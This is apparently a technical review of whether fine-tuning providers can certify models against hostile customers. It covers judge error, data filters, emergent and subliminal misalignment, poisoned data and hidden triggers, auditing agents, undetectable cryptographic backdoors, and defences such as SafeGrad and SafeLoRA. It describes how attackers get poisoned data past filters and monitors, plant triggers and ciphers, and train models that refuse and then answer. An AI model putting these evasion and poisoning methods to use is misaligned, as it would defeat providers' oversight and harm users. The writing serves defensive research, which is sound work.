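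Proving that a model is unsafe is much easier than proving that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities the model assigns them. The true probability of harm can't be lower than that total, even if the search missed most of the harmful answers. An upper bound also has to account for the answers that nobody looked at, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers that are 100 tokens long.

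### Who decides what is harmful?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists three things a quantitative guarantee needs: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification. For language models, the specification is the hardest part because nobody has written down the set of all harmful texts.

A guarantee can avoid defining harm by promising that the output won't change. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, call an output stable if no attacker within the poisoning budget can change any of its tokens. They call it valid if no such attacker can turn it into a member of a predefined harmful set. Stability needs no definition of harm, but it counts harmless changes of wording as failures. In their example of cleaning instructions, beginning with "To"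 instead of "You" would be a failure, just like recommending mixing bleach with ammonia. Stability also makes little sense when the whole fine-tuning file comes from the customer, who is paying for the model to change. That leaves validity, which requires someone to define the harmful set.

Nazeri and colleagues assume a "safety oracle", a function that labels any text as harmful or harmless. It could be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The mathematics works equally well with each, but if the oracle is a word list, the theorem only covers whether text contains banned words.

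People can apply a definition of harm consistently. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators used fixed rules to label model responses as safe or unsafe, and agreed on 182 of 183. But their agreement doesn't mean everyone would accept the rules. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked, whereas Bowen and colleagues gave useless answers a low score. The 2024 immunization paper lets the defender define harm, and concedes that any definition may protect some groups at the expense of others.

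Refusal is easier to recognise than harm, but measuring one isn't the same as measuring the other. A reply that explains the dangers of a request and suggests where to get help is not a refusal, yet it may well be the safest answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compared a measure of compliance with a measure of harmful content on the same fine-tuned models and found that the two did not agree, so a bound on one isn't a bound on the other.

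### When the judge makes mistakes

People can't read millions of answers, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. *BARC-Bench* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether AI agents had done anything unsafe. The model agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90.0% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with one another 93.3% of the time. The reviewers could see the model's verdicts, which may have raised its agreement with them.

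Other judges disagree more. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three widely used automated judges flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the same responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked judges against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges often did little better than chance on attacked models. These were difficult cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. Many of those flags were false alarms, so some published attacks are less successful than they seem.

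Fine-tuning itself can cause a judge to misclassify a model's replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. The judge labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out what such errors do to a safety threshold. If the tester wants a true harm rate below α, the rate that the judge reports must be below

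α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 5% and the limit on harmful answers is 1%, the judge will flag 5% of answers from a perfectly safe model and 5.85% from a model at the limit. But if the FPR is really 4%, the judge will also flag 5.85% of answers from a model that does harm 2.15% of the time. A one-point error in the tester's estimate of the FPR therefore more than doubles the share of harmful answers a model can give and still pass. If the tester estimates the FPR from 100 harmless answers labelled by people, the standard error is about two points.

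Feng and colleagues correct for this uncertainty, and they can keep the chance of approving an unsafe model below a chosen level. Their correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the test answers as on the answers that people labelled. An attacker has every reason to break that assumption by looking for harmful answers that the judge misses:

Pr[harmful] ≤ Pr[flagged] + Pr[harmful but not flagged]

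A certificate that relies on a guardrail model to recognise harm, like the one in *C-SafeGen* (2026), can limit how often the guardrail would flag an answer, but not how often the guardrail is wrong.

### Harmless answers that add up

Even a perfect judge of single answers wouldn't be enough. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give several reasons in *LLM Censorship*. One comes from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable, so no filter can recognise every harmful program that a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but recognising malicious software is hard in practice too.

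They also prove that a filter must allow everything or nothing if the model can put its answer into any reversible code and the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read, because any text might be an encoded harmful one. The proof assumes that the model follows encoding instructions perfectly and that the filter sees only the output, so it doesn't rule out checks on the prompt or on the model's internal states.

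The most important objection for the game is that harmless parts can make a harmful whole. A malicious program may consist of routine functions that each have ordinary uses, and a user can ask for them in separate conversations. This doesn't always help the attacker, who has to know how the parts fit together. Supplying the letters of the alphabet, for example, doesn't reveal a secret written with them. Still, a guarantee that covers this case requires judging all k answers together.

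Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, do this by measuring what the attacker learns. If p is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer to a dangerous question, they define the leakage as

p(after) × log(p(after) / p(before))

An increase from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98, while an increase from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, although both are ninefold. A guarantee then limits the expected leakage over any k questions, for any starting beliefs the attacker may have within a stated class. Leakage is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer. For free text, someone again has to decide which answers count.

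If the answers are suitably independent, k answers that each leak at most ε leak at most kε in total. Suppose the provider allows a total leak of 1 over 100 questions, so each answer may leak 0.01. Suppose also that the most revealing answer would leak 1 without a defence. A simple defence in the paper replaces answers with blanks at random, and it could return the real answer only 1% of the time to meet this limit. Honest users subject to the same defence would get 1% of the usefulness. More selective defences could do better, but the authors prove that every defence of this kind limits what honest users can learn, especially when they want to know much the same things as the attacker.

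A relative guarantee avoids some of this difficulty, because the reference model would have supplied the same harmless parts.

### Five things a guarantee must state

Anyone claiming a guarantee has to state five things: the property it protects, the class of attackers, their budget, the probability of failure and the utility that remains. If any of these is missing, the claim may be true but useless to a provider. The right-hand column gives all five for the earlier example, in which 101 copies of a model vote on whether to answer.

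| Item | What the claim must say | The 101-copy scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What must not happen, who or what judges it, and whether the standard is absolute or relative to a reference model | The system won't switch from refusing to answering one particular request |
| Attacker class | What the attacker controls and knows, and which kinds of training or data the bound covers | Contributors who add any examples they like and know how the scheme works |
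| Budget | How many examples, training steps, jobs, prompts or dollars the attacker has | 39 added examples |
| Failure probability | How often the bound may fail, and whether the chance lies in training, sampling or testing | Zero |
| Utility retained | How much worse the model may be at legitimate tasks than after ordinary fine-tuning | Not stated; each copy learns from only about 1% of the data, so somebody would have to measure it |

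## Can inspecting the data or the finished model rule out harm?

A provider can check a customer's fine-tuning data before training and test the model afterwards. Both checks stop many attacks, especially careless ones, but neither guarantees safety, because researchers have built harmful datasets and models that pass.

### Screening examples by what they contain

The simplest screen is a classifier, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. The provider runs it on every example in the file, then deletes the flagged examples or rejects the whole job. OpenAI offers one as its moderation service, and Meta publishes another called Llama Guard.

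Results depend heavily on the classifier and the data. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, mixed 100 openly harmful examples into 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mixture. With no filter, the harmfulness rate rose from 4% to 98%. OpenAI's moderation service brought it down only to 75%, while Llama Guard brought it down to 7%. They then replaced the harmful examples with 100 that weaken refusal without being openly harmful. This time Llama Guard did worse, leaving a rate of 53%, against 29% with OpenAI's service and 75% with no filter. (These are averages over five runs, which varied a lot.)

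Classifiers also miss harmful text that they can't decode. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, a 2025 benchmark, covers models that have learned to answer harmful requests in cipher. OpenAI's moderation service detected none of the harmful text in six of the seven ciphers and 0.2% of it in the seventh. A monitor that reads the model's internal activations during use detected 97% to 100%, but the researchers didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it.

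A provider can't fix this just by making the filter stricter, because filters also flag harmless examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that Llama Guard flagged 0.6% of the examples in an ordinary collection of harmless instructions. At that rate, a file of 1,000 harmless examples has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one flagged example (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰), so a provider that rejected every file with a flag would reject almost every harmless file of that size. If it tolerated flags on up to 1% of the examples, an attacker could include ten openly harmful ones, which is as many as Qi and colleagues used to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

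Most customers would lose little data if the provider deleted only the flagged examples. But a company that trains a model for toxicologists or content moderators would lose far more than a shoe retailer would.

### Scoring examples by what they do

A provider can estimate how training on an example would change the model, rather than judge whether the example looks harmful. GradShield makes this estimate using gradients.

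Let S be a measure of the model's safety that changes smoothly with the weights. A gradient step on example x, with loss L(x) and step size η, changes the weights by −η∇L(x). To a first approximation, the step changes S by −η∇L(x) · ∇S, so the provider can use

harm score of x = ∇L(x) · ∇S

A positive score means that training on x would make the model less safe. (The full method also accounts for how the optimiser transforms the gradient.) Hu and colleagues define S as the model's raw score for "I", as in "I cannot", minus its raw score for "Sure", where both are candidates for the first token of its reply to a harmful request. One harmful request is enough to get a useful signal.

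They also prove that this score approximates how much safer the finished model would be, on average, if the provider left x out. The error grows with the number of training steps and the square of the step size. The theorem justifies ranking the examples by score, but it doesn't bound how harmful the finished model can be.

In practice, the provider first trains on the whole file, tests the model and serves it if it passes. If it fails, the provider scores every example, removes those with high scores, retrains from the original weights and repeats the test. The provider rejects the job if it can't find a version that is both safe and useful. Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, so it adds roughly 25% to the training time of a four-epoch job, and retraining adds more.

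GradShield cut the harmfulness rate from 98% to 1% on the openly harmful mixture and from 75% to 1% on the less obvious one. It had little effect on the model's usefulness to the customer. The summary score didn't change, and the largest drop in four other tasks was three percentage points. The method was less effective when most of the examples in the file were harmful. With 90% harmful data, the rate was still 95% after one round of filtering and 25% after two.

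But the filter runs only if the trained model fails its safety test. Hu and colleagues assume that this test is accurate, and they explicitly exclude hidden triggers and encoded data, which can let a harmful model pass the test. The score is also weak because it depends entirely on how a reply begins. In Kazdan and colleagues' attack, the models opened with a refusal and then answered. GradShield looks like a good defence against accidents and unsophisticated attackers, but a provider has little reason to trust it against an attacker who has read the paper.

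### Harmless examples that weaken refusal

Wang and colleagues tried to weaken models' refusals using data that contained no harmful requests or answers. Llama Guard flagged 0.0% of their examples. They fine-tuned three open models on the data, then had a language model score the responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On a standard set of 520 requests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 2.82 after training on this data, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data.

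So the harmless-looking data did real damage, though less than harmful data would have done. It also had to make up much of the file. When the researchers varied its share of a 1,000-example dataset, most of the increase in harm came after that share passed 70%. This is a serious obstacle for someone who contributes only part of the file, but not for a customer, who writes all of it.

The damage was also hard to notice in ordinary use. The fine-tuned Llama model refused 3.5% of everyday instructions, compared with 3.0% before training.

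According to Wang and colleagues, the risk depends on both what the examples contain and which of the model's behaviours the training changes. A classifier that sees only the text can't measure that change. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a UK AI Security Institute study, went further and found that checks on individual examples are insufficient in principle.

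### Narrow training with broad effects

Even when a reviewer can see what is wrong with a file, training on it may cause damage far beyond that flaw. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found this effect, called emergent misalignment, in other conditions too, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

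One of the original researchers described control experiments in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Training on secure code caused no misalignment, and training on insecure code caused practically none when the prompts asked for it and gave a reason. The insecure answers had the same kind of flaw whether or not the prompts asked for it, but the context changed what the model learned from them. A filter that checked only the answers would have treated the requested and unrequested insecure code alike.

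The model trained on insecure code that users had not asked for still refused most harmful requests. A provider who measured only refusals could therefore have approved a model that gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to write bad code without becoming generally misaligned, if training adds a penalty for changing its predictions elsewhere. But general misalignment fits the training data with a lower loss and is more robust to small disturbances, so ordinary training tends to produce it.

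To certify a fine-tuning file by reading it, a reviewer has to predict how a model will generalise from the examples. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Reviewers now know about this case, but there may be others.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes the data contains nothing for a reviewer to find. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one copy of a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy became fonder of owls too after training on those lists.

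A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose both copies start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ. For any set of inputs, let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ, and

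Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and usually points partly towards it, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a more careful version of this result. The result holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights, so the method is awkward for a customer, who would need a misaligned copy of the provider's own model.

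Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed that restriction. Their attack worked regardless of which model produced the data and which model trained on it. It also survived 11 defences that inspect or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. According to the researchers, a defender can't filter out the poison even after learning exactly how it got into the dataset. The main experiments instilled attitudes, such as admiration for a political leader, and didn't test whether the same method would make a model help with weapons. The researchers also planted behaviours that only a password would activate. They recommend inspecting the model's internals and auditing it after training, as well as checking the data.

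An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the file. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on "poisoned" examples that had little effect by themselves. When they added clean examples of a similar kind, the models learned a hidden trigger. In one experiment, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the trigger and hardly changed without it. For a harmless trait, answering in German, the rate rose from 0% to 72% as the researchers added more clean data to the same poisoned examples.

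They attribute this to the contrast with clean examples, which helps the model connect the trait with the trigger. Whatever the cause, a provider could train a test model on a suspicious batch, find no harm, and still get a harmful model from the complete file, so a defence can't simply add up harm scores for individual examples.

### Practising against the filter

Attackers can also automate the search for data that gets past a screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model produce examples that would misalign a small research model without being caught by a monitor much like the ones Anthropic runs in production. Claude could test its examples against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

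The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker in this contest. Customers can't usually run a provider's monitor as often as they like, and Anthropic uses other defences as well. But even an ordinary customer can learn something from each rejected file. Bowen and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on poisoned data could make GPT models harmful despite moderation. Automation reduces the human effort an attacker needs to find data that works.

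### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If the provider can't tell from the file whether the model will be harmful, it can test the model. Suppose it draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large collection, and the model answers every one safely. If a share p of the prompts in the collection led to harmful answers, the chance of seeing no failures would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the failure rate p were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean tests in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A provider that sees 3,000 clean tests can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%. After n clean tests, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, so 30,000 clean tests would lower it to about 0.01%.

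This is better in one respect than anything data screening can offer, because it holds regardless of what was in the file or how clever the customer was. The calculation requires only that the provider draw the prompts independently after training and judge the answers correctly. But p is the failure rate for the provider's collection of prompts, and the attacker will choose different ones.

If no prompt is more than r times as likely to come from the attacker as from the collection, the attacker's success rate is at most r × p. If p is 0.1%, that limit is 1% when r is 10, but 100% when r is 1,000, which rules nothing out. An attacker who always sends the same unusual prompt can make r extremely large.

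A model might be safe unless the prompt contains a particular sequence of three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 100 random tokens contains that sequence with probability of about 10⁻¹³. The chance that any of the 3,000 test prompts contains it is about 3 in 10 billion. The provider would almost certainly see no failures and correctly conclude that p is below 0.1%, although the attacker could get a harmful answer every time by including the sequence.

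To have a 95% chance of finding this trigger, the provider would need to test about 30 trillion random prompts, which would take almost a year at a million prompts per second. A four-token trigger would take 100,000 times as long. Testing with realistic prompts instead may not help, because the attacker can pick a sequence that people almost never write.

The provider can find more harmful models by testing prompts that seem likely to reveal a problem. But those prompts are not a random sample, so the same calculation no longer applies.

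### Auditing agents

A provider can search the training data for triggers and ciphers, because a model can't easily learn one that never appears there. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built an AI agent that does this. The agent can read the training file, prompt both the original and fine-tuned models, run code, and give the fine-tuned model the HEx-PHI harmfulness test. If it spots a possible trigger or cipher in the file, it can rewrite the test to include it. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider decides which scores are too high.

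The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. They chose attacks whose individual examples got past OpenAI's moderation. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent flagged the attack, at different false-alarm rates on harmless jobs.

| What the agent could use | Caught at 0% false alarms | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
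| Standard harmfulness test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, both models and a harmfulness test adapted to the file | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the file and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test alone caught only about a fifth of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, because many of the models gave harmful answers only to the right kind of prompt. Access to both the training file and the models helped much more. In one audit, the agent learned a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask both models a question about bombs. The fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, while the original model replied that the message looked scrambled.

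The agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time, with an average detection rate of 56.2%. That average overstates the protection against an adaptive attacker, who would use whichever attack the agent missed most often. Reading a few lines of the file helped least with encoded data, data from a misaligned teacher, and files in which only 1% of the examples were adversarial.

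The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Each setting had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% rate means one false alarm. If those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from nearly zero to 5.4%. But they were repeated audits of the same five jobs, so the rate for other customers is even less certain. Egler and colleagues note that some "false" alarms may be partly justified, since harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety by accident.

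Even a 1% false positive rate could cause many unnecessary investigations. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them from attackers. The agent would flag about 100 honest customers and five or six attackers. A team could review those cases, but if the provider automatically closed every flagged account, most of those accounts would belong to honest customers.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers couldn't use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards stopped it from handling some of the dangerous and encoded material. Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well be better auditors, but attackers can use newer models too.

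Anthropic has also tested auditing on models trained to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three 5% of the time. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide their sabotage, which a customer trying to get past an audit would make a priority.

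### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Better auditors will find more hidden behaviour, but cryptography limits what they can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir considered a company that pays an outside service to train a classifier. The service wants to plant a backdoor in the classifier, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger activates.

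The paper's most general result concerns a tester who can send inputs to the classifier but can't look inside it. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them. The backdoored classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as a classifier without the backdoor.

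To find even one input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers disagree, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can do this except with negligible probability, even by comparing the two classifiers side by side. The attacker, who has the key, can sign a slightly altered version of any input and so control the backdoored classifier's answer.

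Someone who can examine the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove another result for a tester who has the whole network and its training data, but this result covers a much narrower class of models. One of their constructions uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

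These results don't show that a customer can plant an undetectable trigger through a fine-tuning service. In the theorem, the attacker trains the model, whereas a fine-tuning customer supplies data and the provider does the training. The customer would have to choose examples that teach the model to check signatures through ordinary gradient descent, and the theorem doesn't show that this is possible. The result for testers with full access also doesn't cover language models.

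If secure signatures exist, the theorem rules out any efficient test that can reliably detect every hidden trigger, whoever put it there, just by sending prompts to the model. A provider who wants a guarantee has to use something besides the finished model's answers, such as the provider's control over training. Someone who downloads a modified model from a stranger doesn't have that control.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

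A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their idea is easiest to see with a linear function.

Suppose the correct answers are given by a function f that satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The inputs are lists of whole numbers, and the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock. A model computes f correctly on all but 1% of inputs, which an attacker has chosen. To find f(x), the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

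Each of these two inputs is equally likely to be any possible input, so each has a 1% chance of being one the attacker chose. The defender therefore gets the right answer at least 98% of the time, even if x is a trigger. The defender can make an error as unlikely as they want by repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer. The defence works because the attacker can't control which inputs the model receives.

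The 2024 paper gives defences of this general kind for functions close to linear or polynomial ones, and another for functions that a few large Fourier terms describe well. The defender does not need access to the weights or need to know whether there is a backdoor. However, the correct answers must have a known mathematical structure that lets the defender work out the answer for one input from the answers for others.

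Nobody knows of such a structure for the tasks people give language models. A provider can't add random text to a request for a cover letter and then subtract its effect from the reply. The provider could reword each prompt before the model processes it, but a trigger might survive the rewording, and the theorem doesn't bound how often that would happen.

Without a theorem, defenders have to remove backdoors by trial and error. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by steering, which means pushing a model's internal state in a chosen direction as it runs. A direction based on general questions worked no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a defender wouldn't normally know the trigger. This was a small experiment posted on a forum, and it tested only one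 kind of removal.

A fine-tuning provider can always remove a customer's backdoor by reverting to the reference model, but that also removes everything the customer paid for the model to learn. To keep the useful part, the provider has to control what changes during training.

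## Can the training procedure itself keep refusal in place?

A hostile customer chooses the training examples, but the provider controls the training procedure. The provider can add its own examples, penalise changes to the model, block some of those changes, or repair the model afterwards, without working out which of the customer's examples are harmful. In experiments, the best of these methods prevent most of the damage, in one case even when every example from the customer is harmful. But nobody has proved that any of them works for every set of examples, and the attackers in the experiments weren't trying to get around them.

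### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest method is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's data. The training program then minimises

L_task(θ) + ρ × L_safe(θ)

L_task is the loss on the customer's examples, L_safe is the loss on the provider's, and ρ sets the balance between them.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one version of this, SafeInstr, on Google's Gemma-3-4B. The test used 100 safety examples and a customer file of 1,000 examples, most of which taught the model to label film reviews as positive or negative. When 5% of the file was harmful, SafeInstr held the harmfulness rate to 3.1%, against 34.9% for plain fine-tuning. When 25% was harmful, the rate was 37.5%, against 53.8%. A more elaborate method, Lisa, alternates between the two datasets and discourages the weights from moving far at each switch. Its harmfulness rate rose from 13.1%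 to 44.5% as the harmful share of the file rose from 5% to 25%.

The two losses pull the weights in different directions. Yi and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between their gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was 0.02 for a harmless file, −0.05 for a file that was a quarter harmful and −0.16 for an entirely harmful one. These values are small, but the conflict could add up over the roughly 1,000 steps in each run.

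### Penalising drift from the reference model

Instead of teaching refusals again, the provider can penalise the model for moving away from the reference model, θ₀:

L_task(θ) + λ × drift(θ, θ₀)

The obvious measure of drift is the distance between the old and new weights. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting this distance, to test whether keeping it small keeps the model safe. Between step 60 and step 600, the harmfulness rate rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Harmless training moved the weights more than twice as far. When they limited drift in the model's internal states, the harmfulness rate rose from 12% to 59% while the measured drift barely changed.

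A model has so many weights that many different small changes would make it comply with harmful requests. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues let each weight matrix change only along a random direction, and harmful training still worked in every trial. A defence that blocks a few known bad directions therefore leaves many others open.

Their own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), penalises drift at a single place. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last internal state, h, by a fixed vector for that token. SBR takes a few harmful prompts and keeps h close to its original value at the end of each one:

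L_task(θ) + λ × average of ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

When 30% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Llama-3.1-8B had a harmfulness rate of 7.3% using SBR with eight prompts, compared with 74.3% using plain fine-tuning. SBR also cut the rate on requests containing a hidden trigger from 65.7% to 4.7%. In a test with 10% harmful data, even one prompt lowered the rate to about 6%, apparently because the model represents very different harmful requests in similar ways.

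These results didn't hold under harsher conditions. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested SBR with entirely harmful files and a learning rate 20 times higher. Averaged over five models and three sets of requests for malicious code, the harmfulness rate was 73.1% with SBR and 95.1% with no defence. One likely reason is that SBR fixes the internal state only at the end of the prompt, so it directly controls only the first token of the reply.

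### What a limit on drift proves

Drift in the model's outputs is more useful for a proof than drift in its weights. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single prompt is

D = Σ P_new(answer) × ln(P_new(answer) / P_ref(answer))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability q and the fine-tuned model does so with probability p. Sorting the answers into harmful and harmless can't increase the divergence, so

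p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

If q is 1% and D is at most 0.02 nats, p can be at most about 3.6%. Pinsker's inequality, |p − q| ≤ √(D/2), is easier to use but gives a looser limit of 11%.

This theorem holds whatever was in the customer's file. Its guarantee is relative to the reference model, so it doesn't need a definition of harm beyond the one used to obtain q. But the 3.6% limit applies to a single answer. An attacker who asks 20 times could have a 52% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 18% for the reference model.

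The more serious problem is that training methods control only the average divergence over a set of prompts, the same problem Entesari and Fazlyab found with average loss. A limit of 0.02 nats on the average over 1,000 prompts allows a total of 20 nats. Raising the chance of a harmful answer to one prompt from 1% to 100% requires ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. The fine-tuned model could therefore always answer four such prompts harmfully, match the reference model on the other 996, and stay within the limit.

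Some methods measure the divergence in the other direction, weighting the log ratio by the reference model's probabilities. Certain harm then requires an infinite divergence, but a 90% chance of harm requires only 2.2 nats, so eight prompts could reach 90%.

It also matters whether the limit applies to whole answers or to single tokens. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 100 tokens, which would allow a 58% chance of harm.

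Finally, a penalty doesn't cap the divergence, because the total loss still falls if harmful training lowers L_task by more than the penalty adds. The provider can measure the divergence afterwards on its own prompts, but this leaves out the prompts that only the attacker knows. Enforcing a limit on every response at serving time would cover those prompts, but it is not a training method.

### Projecting out the dangerous part of an update

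Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad to remove the conflict they had measured between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient. At each step the program computes both, g_task and g_safe. If their dot product is negative, it replaces the customer's gradient with

g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

and then updates the weights using g′ + ρ g_safe. If the dot product isn't negative, it leaves g_task alone.

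For example, a model with only two weights might have a customer's gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). Training moves weights against the gradient, so the customer's data would push the second weight up, which makes the model less safe. The projection changes (3, −1) to (3, 0), which removes that push and leaves the first weight's update unchanged, so the model can still learn from the customer's data through the first weight.

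SafeGrad's safety loss measures how far the model being fine-tuned diverges from the reference model on the provider's harmful prompts. In the film-review experiment, SafeGrad's harmfulness rate was 3.3% when 5% of the data was harmful and 4.2% when 25% was. SafeInstr's rate with 25% harmful data was 37.5%. SafeGrad's accuracy on the reviews was 93.9%, almost the same as with plain fine-tuning.

A small enough step along the projected direction can't raise the safety loss on the current batch. This property is useful but weak, because it covers only the provider's prompts in that batch and ignores the curvature that can lead later steps back towards harm. The experiments also used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so the actual step may not follow the projected direction.

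SafeLoRA applies a projection after training has finished. It subtracts the weights of the model before safety training from those of the model after it, and treats the difference as the set of directions that matter for safety. Let Π be the projection onto those directions and ΔW the change that LoRA training made to a weight matrix. Then

replace ΔW with ΠΔW if the two are less similar than a chosen threshold

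SafeLoRA needs no safety examples and no further training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared it with ordinary LoRA on harmless tasks with checkable answers. They tried several settings and picked the most accurate SafeLoRA model and the safest one. Each table cell gives task accuracy, then the harmfulness rate.

| Model and task | Ordinary LoRA | Most accurate SafeLoRA | Safest SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
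| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5%, 6.9% | 67.8%, 3.2% | 49.7%, 2.5% |
| Llama-1B, science questions | 55.4%, 10.8% | 47.4%, 8.3% | 46.3%, 6.0% |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | 72.8%, 8.5% | 79.1%, 6.9% | 78.1%, 6.6% |
| Qwen-8B, science questions | 77.7%, 5.7% | 75.9%, 9.7% | 67.8%, 6.6% |

SafeLoRA usually made the Llama models safer but less capable. The loss in capability was small for the most accurate Llama-8B model on mathematics, but it was as much as nine points on science questions. Qwen-4B became both safer and better at mathematics. Qwen-8B got worse at science, and even its safest SafeLoRA version was slightly more harmful than the version without SafeLoRA.

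SafeLoRA does no better than plain fine-tuning when the data is hostile. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied it to three models after training them on data that was 10% harmful. The average harmfulness rate was 44.5% with SafeLoRA and 43.5% without it.

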